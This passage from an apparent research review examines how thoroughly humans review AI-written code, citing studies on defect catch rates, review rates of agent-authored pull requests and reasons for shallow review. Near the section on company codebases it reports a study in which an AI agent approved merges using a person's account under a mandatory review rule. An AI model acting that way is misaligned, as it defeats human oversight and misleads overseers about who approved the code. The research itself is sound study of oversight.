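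The 516 successes out of 890 reviews don't give a catch rate, because the researchers found the successes and the misses by different methods, and the misses include only defects that someone later discovered. The sample is more useful for comparing types of defect.

| Type of defect | Caught in review | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
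| Faulty synchronization | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Exposure of a resource to the wrong users or programs | 15 | 35 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Faulty input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers caught every dangerous function in the sample, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available. A reviewer can recognise such a function by name. They were much worse at finding flaws that require looking at more of the program or trying to run it. Of the six steps, they were good at reading the changed lines and weak at most of the later ones. A missing permission check counts as an access control flaw, and SQL injection as an input validation flaw.

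The sampling method may exaggerate some of these contrasts. The researchers included a synchronization error that a reviewer caught if they judged the code potentially vulnerable, but they included one that reviewers missed only if the project had filed it as a security bug. Developers may file many such errors as ordinary bugs, so the sample could make reviewers look better at catching them than they are. This bias is a poor explanation for the access control results, because access control flaws are security matters whether or not a reviewer catches them.

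Paul and colleagues also found that the number of directories a change touched was the strongest predictor of reviewers missing its security defect. The odds that they caught the defect were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix. Reviewers did better on files they had often reviewed before, but reviewers who had done the most reviews overall did worse, perhaps from fatigue or lack of time.

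Several of the usual measures of depth were poor predictors of whether a review caught the defect. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, and reviews with more comments were slightly more likely to miss the defect. Longer reviews were more successful, but the researchers measured length as the time until the project merged or abandoned the change. That includes the time the author spends fixing and resubmitting the change after a reviewer catches a flaw, so the result doesn't show that more careful reading made longer reviews more successful.

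Reviewers do sometimes notice the harder types. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from the programming language PHP and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. This shows the range of problems reviewers notice, but not the share they catch, because a reviewer who points out one missing permission check may have overlooked ten others that the comments don't record.

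### Experiments with AI-written code

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how many known vulnerabilities people find when they review AI-written code. Related experiments concern other tasks. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compares developers who write security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot, and *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) tests how well people repair vulnerabilities with help from an AI model.

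The nearest experiment used human-written code that participants believed to be partly AI-written. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners to review four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. The code came from versions of two open-source projects that predate Copilot and ChatGPT. The researchers labelled some passages as written by a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference in behaviour came from the label, not the code.

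An eye tracker recorded how long each participant's gaze rested on a passage and how far it jumped between stops. Short jumps indicate detailed reading rather than scanning. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but the length of their jumps barely changed. Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background for understanding the intent.

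Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but didn't record which reviewers found them, so nobody knows whether the extra attention helped reviewers find more faults. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. That correlation is hard to interpret, because people also look longer at a bug once they have noticed it.

The rates for human-written code are the best available guide to how reviewers would do with AI-written code until someone tests that directly. The comparison isn't reassuring, because models and reviewers seem to share some weaknesses. In LSCBench, models rarely succeeded at tasks that involved withholding sensitive information. In the Chromium OS sample, most defects that exposed a resource to the wrong users or programs had escaped review, as had most access-control flaws.

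### How much a deeper review adds

No study described here gave reviewers the same vulnerable code and varied only how thoroughly they examined it, so there is no reliable estimate of the effect of depth. The evidence suggests that some kinds of extra effort help more than others. Spending longer on the same lines may achieve little. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, all the evidence of the vulnerability was on the screen, and people who took longer didn't find significantly more vulnerabilities.

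In theory, a second reviewer should help. If each reviewer independently has a 21% chance of noticing the unchecked number, at least one of two reviewers will notice it 38% of the time, and at least one of three 51% of the time. For the SQL injection, a second reviewer would raise the rate from 65% to 88%. Real gains are probably smaller, because colleagues tend to know and overlook the same things. That may be why Paul and colleagues found no significant benefit from additional reviewers. A second reviewer who knows a different part of the system, or more about security, probably helps more than one with the same background as the first.

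Attacking a running program can reveal vulnerabilities that reviewers miss when they read its code. In a comparison using nine versions of the same web application, reviewers read the code and an automatic scanner attacked the running program. The reviewers found 71 vulnerabilities and the scanner found 39, including 19 that the reviewers also found. The reviewers missed 20 of the 91 known vulnerabilities, or 22%, even though they were looking specifically for security flaws. The scanner missed 52, so it couldn't have replaced them. The true miss rates are higher if both methods missed any vulnerabilities.

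## How much human review AI-written changes receive

By early 2026, AI-written changes in public projects were about as likely as human-written ones to get some attention from a person. But that person was more often the developer who had asked for the change, and in most of the data, independent review was less common than for human-written changes. People also wrote fewer comments per line of AI-written code. The published figures conflict, mostly because researchers disagree about what to count as a review, and none of them measures how closely anyone read the code.

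### Who comments on agent-authored pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI coding agents for GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset that several other studies also use. Of the pull requests examined, 61.4% had no recorded review by either a person or an AI. AI reviewers alone commented on another 22.7%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

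These figures reflect differences between projects more than differences between AI and human authors. Duma and colleagues compared agent-authored and human-authored pull requests in projects for which they had both. In those projects, 71.1% of the agent-authored pull requests had a recorded review, slightly more than the 65.5% of human-authored ones. Their counts imply that in all the other projects, only about 26% of agent-authored pull requests had one. Anyone who compared the overall rate for agent-authored pull requests with a typical human rate would therefore mistake a difference between projects for an effect of AI authorship.

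In projects with both agent-authored and human-authored pull requests, people commented on 30.1% of the agent-authored ones and 30.8% of the human-authored ones, so the slightly higher overall review rate for agent-authored pull requests came from AI reviewers. Among pull requests that had a review, only people commented on 8.1% of the agent-authored ones, compared with 25.2% of the human-authored ones.

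Human comments also differed in content. About 26% of those on agent-authored pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% on human-authored ones. Such an instruction doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code. Among pull requests that drew any human comments, those written by agents averaged 1.4 comments each and those written by people averaged 2.4, not counting commands to agents and other bots. These counts still include remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), because Duma and colleagues couldn't reliably separate them from technical criticism.

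### When the only reviewer is the person who ran the agent

Agarwal and colleagues examined who took part in code reviews across 2,860 public projects that had both agent-authored and human-authored pull requests. The figures below are averages for merged pull requests, with each project weighted equally.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
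| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The comparison depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. If that developer counts as a reviewer, 65.5% of agent-authored changes (40.1 + 4.6 + 20.8) had a reviewer other than the author, 17.5 percentage points more than the 48.0% of human-authored changes (18.7 + 29.3). If that developer counts as the author, the share for agent-authored changes drops to 25.4% (4.6 + 20.8), which is 22.6 points below the share for human-authored changes.

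The 25.4% figure is the right one for independent review, because the developer who directed the work probably shares any misunderstanding in the instructions. For example, a developer who forgot to tell the agent that vacation records are private may not notice that the page shows them to everyone. The 40.1% figure still has some value, because a developer who reviews an agent's code is reading something they didn't write, unlike a developer who reviews their own hand-written change.

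The same choice produces an even larger contrast in *On Autopilot?* by Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), which compared the AI-written pull requests in AIDev with human-written ones from the same projects and months. It counted how many had no comment or review from anyone but the account that opened them. Among merged pull requests, this was true of 19.8% of human-written ones, 79.0% of AI-written ones opened by a person, and 1.7% of AI-written ones opened by an agent's own account. Much of the difference between the two AI-written groups probably comes from the way feedback was counted. If Copilot's account opens a pull request, a single comment from the developer who gave Copilot the task counts as outside feedback.

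Gao and colleagues also found that newcomers' AI-written changes got the least scrutiny. 87% of merged pull requests from people with no earlier code in the project had no outside feedback, compared with 61% of those from the contributors who had written the most. They suggest that newcomers may have used AI for easy tasks, but didn't check what the tasks were.

Both studies find that AI-written changes receive less independent review than human-written ones, but they disagree about the size of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues found that nobody other than the developer who invoked the AI took part in 74.6% of AI-written changes, close to the 79.0% that Gao and colleagues found. The equivalent figures for human-written changes are 52.0% and 19.8%, so the gap is 23 percentage points in the first study and 59 in the second. This may partly be because Agarwal and colleagues included projects with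 as few as ten stars and weighted every project equally, and many small projects probably have only one active developer.

### Why the studies disagree

The averaging method can also change whether AI-written changes appear to be reviewed more or less often than others. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed public projects from 224 organizations that do AI work, with data up to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks. For May 2026, pooling all the changes gave review rates of 69.6% for AI-written changes and 78.4% for the others. Averaging the projects' rates instead, with more weight given to projects with more core contributors, gave 78.4% for AI-written changes and 76.2% for the others.

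The likely reason is that a few projects merge very large numbers of AI-written changes with little review. These projects dominate the pooled rate but have less influence on the weighted one. The pooled rate is therefore the better guide to how much unreviewed AI-written code exists, while the weighted rate better reflects how most contributors' projects behave. The weighted rate showed no consistent gap between AI-written changes and other changes.

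The next table shows how much the results depend on such decisions. Each percentage is the share of changes *without* human review, as the study defined it.

| Study and changes counted | What counts as human review | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, merged or not | Any comment from a person | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, average project, whole period | Any person taking part, including the author | 34.5% | 30.5% |
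| Agarwal and colleagues, pooled, February 2026 | The same | about 12% | about 14% |
| Gao and colleagues, opened by a person | A comment or review from anyone else | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Gao and colleagues, opened by an agent | The same | 1.7% | 19.8% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, pooled, May 2026 | A formal review by someone else | 30.4% | 21.6% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, weighted, May 2026 | The same | 21.6% | 23.8% |

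The human-written column also contains AI-written changes that left no trace, which tends to narrow the gaps. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026 and call that a minimum.

Bots also cause errors in counts of human review. AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments on agent-authored pull requests in the shared projects that Duma and colleagues studied. Some bots use ordinary user accounts, so the researchers had to remove more than a thousand comments wrongly attributed to people.

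People can also inspect a change without leaving any record. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read it and approved it without commenting. This alone could explain why their unreviewed rates for both kinds of author are so much higher than those of Bodkin and colleagues, who counted silent approvals as reviews. A developer may also have read an agent's code in an editor before the pull request existed.

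Reviews that leave no trace in pull requests may become more common. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes Delta, a tool from the code-editor company Zed, in which developers review and merge changes within their conversations with an agent. Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, so a study based on pull requests would miss all 570 changes that 33 people had made to it by mid-September 2026.

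*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared the size, review and path to merging of 2,275 AI-written and 2,275 human-written merged pull requests from popular Python projects. Most of the differences it found were small in practice.

### Changes since 2025

In the pooled data from Agarwal and colleagues, the share of merged agent-authored pull requests that received no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% in February 2026, while the share for human-authored pull requests stayed at about 14%. A few very active projects can't account for the whole fall, because the share of projects that merged all their agent-authored pull requests unreviewed also dropped, from 34% to 13%.

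Independent review improved less. In these figures, a comment from the developer who invoked the agent counts as human review. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of the change came from more pull requests getting some review, rather than from more people joining the reviews.

Projects also seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, the no-review rate for agents' changes was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes ranged from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this pattern as a judgement about risk. If they are right, an overall no-review rate overstates the danger, because a fault in a test usually does less harm to users than a fault in the program.

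The organizations that Bodkin and colleagues studied showed no similar improvement. Their pooled review rate for AI-written changes was 71.4% in October 2025 and 71.2% the following June, with some large swings in between. They had less room to improve because they were already reviewing most of these changes in 2025.

In one study, individual reviewers' oversight appeared to weaken over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests during roughly the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79, and requests for changes fell by half.

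Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller either. The typical wait between opening and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to longer queues rather than slower reading.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their trend as the opposite of this one, but both could be correct. Yu and colleagues looked only at reviews that took place, so their data exclude pull requests that nobody reviewed. A project can review more of its changes while its reviewers write less about each. The periods also differ, since the reviewer data end at about the time the no-review rate began its long fall.

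Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments suggests less careful inspection, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also produce this pattern, since reviewers who find less to criticise will approve more and comment less. Companies updated all four main agents in the study during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) repeats part of the analysis on AIDev and gets the same result, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show why comments fell.

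### What comments and speed show about depth

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers "exchange 11.8% more rounds" when the code comes from an agent. This widely cited figure seems to show that people put more effort into reviewing AI-written code. The study covered 278,790 conversations attached to specific lines of code in 300 projects, and a person was reviewing an agent's code in only 6,519 of them.

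The "rounds" are comments, including the agent's replies. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about one extra comment in every five conversations. When a person commented on an agent's code, the agent replied about two-thirds of the time, which could account for the whole increase without any extra work by people. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some edits into a separate pull request, and the agent promised to do so but then said it couldn't create one. This made the conversation longer without making the review deeper. The 11.8% figure also excludes changes that received no comments.

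Zhong and colleagues also found that when people opened a conversation about human-written code, 31% of their first comments were questions to understand the change, compared with 17% for agents' code. They more often told agents what to do without explaining a problem or asking a question (33%, compared with 12% for human-written code). The reviewers may have been less curious about the agents' reasons, or may have found that direct instructions worked better.

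Reviewers are writing far fewer comments per changed line, on both AI-written changes and others. In the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026, they wrote 1.44 on AI-written changes and 1.82 on the rest. These rates cover only changes that a person reviewed.

Larger changes account for most of this drop in comments per line. Based on the published totals, the average reviewed change with no trace of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. AI-written changes also drew 1.1 comments each in June 2026 but averaged about 770 lines, so reviewers left fewer comments per line on them. Reviewers may have skimmed more of this code. But Bodkin and colleagues included automatically generated files and copies of outside code in their line counts, which lowers the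 comment rate.

Merge speed gives firmer evidence, at least for 2025. Among the merged pull requests from May 2025 that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the median time from opening to merging was about 20 minutes for agent-authored ones and about five hours for human-written ones. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can cover about 67 lines in 20 minutes. Anyone who first saw a larger change when the pull request opened can't have studied it thoroughly in that time, but the developer who invoked the agent could have read it beforehand.

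By early 2026, the median time to merge had risen to between two and three hours for agents' work and about eight hours for people's. Two hours is enough for a careful review of a typical change, so the merge times no longer rule out careful review, though they don't show that it happened.

AI-written code gets fewer independent reviewers than human-written code in most samples, and they comment less on each line. We don't know whether they also read it less carefully. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers looked longer at code when they believed an AI tool had written it, but they knew they were taking part in a study.

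### Company codebases

Much less is known about private code, and most of the figures come from companies that sell AI tools or software for measuring developers' work. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's own pull requests got substantive review comments before it introduced an AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. The 54% includes the AI reviewer's comments, so it doesn't measure human review. People still decide whether to approve each change.

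Anthropic's later figures make it less likely that the 16% was low only because most changes had nothing wrong with them. InfoQ reported in 2026 that the AI reviewer raised issues in 31% of pull requests under 50 lines and 84% of those over 1,000 lines, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. If the findings were mostly sound, human reviewers had been leaving many problems unmentioned. But Anthropic was promoting the tool, and engineers may not mark a finding as incorrect when they ignore it.

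Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses records from 22,000 developers at companies that use Faros' analytics software. Faros compared each company's periods of lowest and highest AI use, and reports that 31% more pull requests merged without any review when AI use was high. If this figure refers to the number of unreviewed pull requests rather than their share of all merged pull requests, it doesn't show that review became less common. Faros also reports that the number of coding tasks roughly tripled. If merged pull requests grew at anything like that rate, the share without review would have fallen.

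Faros found that the median time in review grew more than fivefold, but this figure includes waiting. Practitioners interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported spending more time on review. But reviewers can spend more hours in total and still have less time for each change. Anthropic says that code output per engineer tripled in a year, so its reviewers would have needed three times as many hours to review code at the same pace.

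Some people at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They add that none of the leading AI companies has published a measure of how well its staff understand what their agents write. Approval records can't substitute for such a measure, because an approval doesn't always mean that a person reviewed the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found that in 27% of merges under a mandatory review rule at one fintech startup, the only approval came from an AI agent using a person's account.

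## Why reviewers may look less closely at AI-written code

Reviewers may read AI-written code less closely because there is so much of it, because it looks finished, or because they trust the tool that wrote it. Experiments support parts of these explanations, but none appears to have shown that any of these factors makes independent reviewers miss more defects. Many reviewers say they trust AI-written changes less than human-written ones and want more evidence before approving them.

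### More code than people can read

Coding agents let each developer submit more changes without giving colleagues more time to review them. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week on review, at an hour per change, and starts receiving 80 changes a week. Without another 30 hours for review, the team can keep spending an hour on each change and let the backlog grow by 30 changes a week. After ten weeks, 300 changes will be waiting, and a new one will wait six weeks for review. The team can instead review every change but cut the time for each to 37.5 minutes, or it can merge 30 of the 80 changes unreviewed.

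How much reviewers miss by hurrying determines whether shorter reviews or fewer reviews let more vulnerabilities through. Suppose eight of the 80 changes contain a vulnerability and an hour-long review has a 50% chance of catching it. If the team skips 30 changes at random, it will review about five of the eight vulnerable ones and catch 2.5 on average. Shorter reviews of all 80 changes will do better if they catch more than 31% of the vulnerabilities. Longer reviews weren't significantly more successful in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, so moderately shorter reviews might miss few additional vulnerabilities. But in a real project, the evidence may be in other files, and a hurried reviewer might not look for it.

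Agarwal and colleagues collected many accounts of this pressure from blogs and Reddit. One writer thought an engineer reviewing 200 AI-written pull requests in one work cycle would be "skimming, not reading". Another found a few hours of reading AI-generated code more draining than writing code for twice as long.

Workload alone doesn't explain what happened in public projects. The share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell steeply between mid-2025 and early 2026, but it would have risen if teams had coped with heavier workloads by skipping reviews. In the data from Yu and colleagues, the time a pull request waited for review had almost no correlation with approval (0.08, not statistically significant). Approval rose with the number of agents' pull requests a person had already reviewed and barely changed with the calendar date. If growing workloads were the main cause, the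 date should probably have mattered more.

### Larger changes

A reviewer with a fixed amount of time can spend less of it on each line of a large change. A change that touches many parts of a program also takes more background knowledge to review, which may be why reviewers in the Chromium OS study missed more security defects in changes that spanned many directories.

It is less clear that AI-written changes are larger. They were larger in the projects Bodkin and colleagues studied, but Agarwal and colleagues found that published studies conflict, with some reporting that agents' pull requests are smaller and more focused than people's. Size also can't explain why reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study wrote fewer comments over time, because the typical pull request didn't grow.

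The complexity of a change may matter more than its length. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed edits. The developers accepted more of the incorrect edits when the code was more complex. Whether an edit was labelled as written by a person or by an AI made no significant difference.

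Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses data from the same survey. The size of a pull request affected initial trust for 58% of respondents when an AI wrote it and for 45% when a person did. This suggests that reviewers are more wary of large changes from AI tools, but they may still lack the time to read them closely.

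### Polished code and passing tests

Reviewers can take clumsy names and inconsistent formatting in human-written code as signs that the author was hurried or inexperienced. An AI tool can write tidy code even when the logic is wrong, so reviewers lose those signs. Agarwal and colleagues call this quality of AI-written code "surface plausibility". In their sources, practitioners describe senior developers who approve code because it looks professional and miss subtle bugs in it.

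Passing tests can mislead a reviewer too, especially if the agent wrote them. An agent building the vacation page might assume that any employee may see any record. It might then test that the page displays the right number of days, but it would have no reason to test that the page refuses a request for a colleague's record. All the tests would pass even though the permission check is missing.

An experiment with security patches gives some support to this explanation. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 79 students and 14 professionals. Participants chose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities in Java code. The researchers told them that both patches compiled and passed the relevant tests. Afterwards, 86% agreed that readability had influenced their decisions, and 82% agreed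 that code comments had.

When participants explained their choices in their own words, students mentioned security in 49% of their answers and professionals in 27%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because the patches had passed their tests. That explanation is tentative because there were only 14 professionals. In the few answers that described a conflict between readability and security, participants tended to choose the patch that seemed more secure.

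Reviewers say they are less willing to accept tests as proof when an AI wrote the change. Rahman and colleagues asked what most often convinces respondents that they have checked a change enough to approve it:

| What convinces the reviewer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer's own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
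| An explanation from the author, or from the person who prompted the AI | 15.9% | 8.8% |

Many respondents also know that polished code can be wrong. Of the 158 who said AI-authored changes were harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, and 16% mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations. Respondents may still miss a particular flaw, but few seem to think a passing test is enough to approve a change.

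### Trust in the tool

People may stop checking a tool's work after seeing it succeed many times. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on this problem. The researchers gave 47 people, 85% of them students, five small security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 worked without AI.

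The AI group wrote secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks, but rated their own answers as more secure on all five. One member of the group asked for code to sign a message, added a missing import, checked that the code worked and submitted it with a security flaw. On a task about restricting access to files, people with insecure answers gave the assistant an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 among people with secure answers, though only about four people in the AI group solved that task securely.

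The results are weaker than they first appear. In the most striking one, 36% of the AI group wrote code open to SQL injection. The paper's text gives 7% for the other group (one person out of 14), but its table gives 21% (three people), and only 21% makes that group's results add up. With three people, the difference is no longer statistically significant. The overall effect of AI access on security also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056) after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

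Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI assistance makes people's code less secure. According to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Sandoval and colleagues found that students who used Codex introduced at most 10% more critical security bugs. Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot improved security on complex problems and made no significant difference on simpler ones.

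In the paper's own experiment, 44 professional developers each did one Java task with Copilot and one without. Copilot helped them write working code but didn't significantly improve its security. Many participants didn't recognise that their finished code was insecure, even though the researchers had said they would assess its security. Only two mentioned security in their prompts. The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues reported therefore has more support than their finding that AI makes code less secure.

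The participants in all these experiments were writing code with the tool, not reviewing a colleague's pull request. The closest evidence on reviewers is Yu and colleagues' finding that approvals of agents' work rose.

People who had reviewed work by several agents became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This pattern could reflect improvements in all three agents, but not in just one.

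Trust in AI-written review comments can also affect where reviewers look. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected their attention, and they found more minor issues but no additional serious ones.

### No author to ask

A reviewer puzzled by a line of human-written code can ask the author why it is there. A developer who prompted an agent may know what the feature is for but not why the agent chose a particular library or left out a check. The reviewer then has to work out what the code is meant to do before judging whether it does so safely. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, a post by the security consultancy SRLabs, names permissions and payments among the areas where this is most dangerous. Code in these areas can look correct but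 still break an unwritten rule.

The survey by Rahman and colleagues suggests that reviewers of AI-written code lose a source of help. To check complicated logic, 71% of respondents ask the author of a human-written change for clarification, but only 50% ask the person who prompted an AI-written one. When respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on them, understanding the intent from the pull request's description came first for human-written changes and fourth for AI-written ones, while running the code rose from seventh to fifth.

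These answers describe a different kind of review that is not obviously shallower. Running the code may reveal flaws that an author's confident explanation would have hidden. Unclear ownership would also make 29% of respondents stop and ask for more information about an AI-authored change, compared with 15% for a human-authored one. A reviewer under time pressure might instead approve code without understanding it, as some practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues fear.

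Having no human author to question isn't always a great loss, since people forget why they wrote something or leave the project. An agent can also answer questions about its code, and the original prompt can show what the developer wanted, as it did for some participants in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment. But some reviewers give little weight to an AI's account of its own work. One respondent told Rahman and colleagues, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

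### The same person directs and approves

The developer who invoked an agent is often the only person to review its code, and may share any misunderstanding in the prompt.

The experiment by Perry and colleagues is more relevant to people checking code they asked an AI to write than to independent review, because each participant both instructed the AI and decided whether its answer was good enough. In one task, a program had to open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. One participant asked the assistant to add this restriction and accepted code that checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. That check accepts `/safedir/../secrets`, where the two dots lead back out of the folder. The participant had asked for the right restriction but didn't see that the code failed to enforce it. A second person might have known this trick, but wouldn't necessarily have noticed the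 problem either.

The developer who instructed the agent has some advantages as a reviewer, since they know what the change is for and may have read each edit as the agent made it. For human-written code, McIntosh and colleagues found only an inconsistent link between self-approval and defects. No study appears to have compared these developers with independent reviewers on how many defects they catch in AI-written code.

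### Reviewers who become more suspicious

Knowing that an AI wrote a change can also make people stricter. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 53% of respondents reported high or very high initial trust in human-authored pull requests, but only 16% reported the same for AI-authored ones. Most (61%) said they require more evidence before approving an AI-authored change. If they couldn't verify part of a change in the time available, 44% said they would block it if an AI wrote it, compared with 19% if a person did.

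Respondents were describing what they think they do, and some questions invited a contrast, such as one about what makes AI-authored changes harder to approve. They also didn't report using more methods to check complicated logic in AI-authored changes (an average of 2.9, compared with 3.0 for human-authored changes), but they reported relying less on trust and more on tests or on rewriting part of the code themselves.

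Developers don't always check AI-generated code, even when they don't fully trust it. In a Sonar survey cited by SRLabs, 96% of developers didn't fully trust such code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it.

Iannone and colleagues tested whether people are suspicious of code they believe an AI wrote. After participants chose between two patches, the researchers told them that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them choose again. In fact, the AI models GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches. Participants abandoned their first choice in 17.2% of cases when they believed an AI had written it and in 6.5% when they believed a person had.

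The students accounted for the whole difference, since the professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label. Switching also isn't evidence that participants reviewed the code more deeply or would find more defects, because the code hadn't changed and some participants admitted that they simply preferred the human's patch.

Other experiments with labels have had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Huang and colleagues, in which 37 students were slightly less likely to accept pull requests labelled as machine-written. In another, Tang and colleagues found that their 28 participants did more of some kinds of checking, and performed better, when they knew that an AI model had written the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that participants who didn't know were unreliable at recognising AI-written code. Suspicion can therefore help only if reviewers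 have some sign that AI wrote the code, and a label may lose its effect once nearly every change has one.

Approval records suggest that suspicion can fade. In January 2025, the reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues approved agents' pull requests less often than people's, but by June they approved agents' work more often. Yet in a survey by Rahman and colleagues, respondents who had reviewed many AI-authored changes were only slightly less distrustful than those who had reviewed few. Reviewers may still say they distrust AI while approving more of its code, or the code may have improved enough to satisfy people who still distrust it.

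### A theory of when review gets better or worse

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain how these pressures fit together. They sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026 and had an AI model tag what the writers said about code review. They then turned the tags into a theory, largely by hand, with 26 constructs, such as review load and review depth, and 67 relationships between them. In the theory, for example, higher review load and polished code both reduce review depth, while suspicion of AI increases it.

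Their main conclusion is that whether review gets better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review, not on AI itself. Two teams might each receive 80 changes a week and have time to review 50. If one team's reviewers can identify the 30 lowest-risk changes and skip those, that team will suffer less harm than the other, which merges whatever it hasn't reviewed by the end of the week.

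The theory contains several feedback loops. In one, a heavy load leads reviewers to skim, so they get less practice at spotting subtle faults, and authors learn less from their comments. The team's reviewing skills decline, which makes later reviews less effective even if the load stays the same. The same loop can also improve reviews, because a suspicious reviewer who reads closely learns what kinds of mistakes agents make and gets better at finding them.

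Another loop involves comprehension debt, the researchers' term for the gap between the code a team owns and the code it understands. When a reviewer skims an agent's change, perhaps nobody on the team learns how it works. The next change to the same part of the program is harder to review, because the reviewer must first make sense of the earlier one. Without extra time, the reviewer checks less of the new change, and the gap widens. The theory also predicts that comprehension debt will grow if reviewers concentrate on overall design and leave the details to automated tools, even if they review the design thoroughly.

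The theory synthesizes opinions, so it describes what practitioners believe about review but doesn't test whether they are right. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their sources over-represent outspoken early adopters, include companies promoting their products, and may include documents written by AI. The model that tagged the statements may have made mistakes, and other researchers could have inferred different relationships from the same material.

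The theory also gives the direction of each relationship but not its size. If a team is both overloaded and suspicious, the theory can't predict whether its reviews will become deeper or shallower, so almost any result would be consistent with the theory as a whole. Its separate propositions are easier to test. One is that expertise improves review, though years of experience seem to be a poor measure of expertise. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, a 2026 study of professional software engineers who used AI coding tools, experience did not reliably predict how securely they worked. If the theory is right about expertise, the relevant kind is probably more specific, such as knowledge of the program or of how attackers think.

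## How long AI-introduced defects survive after merging

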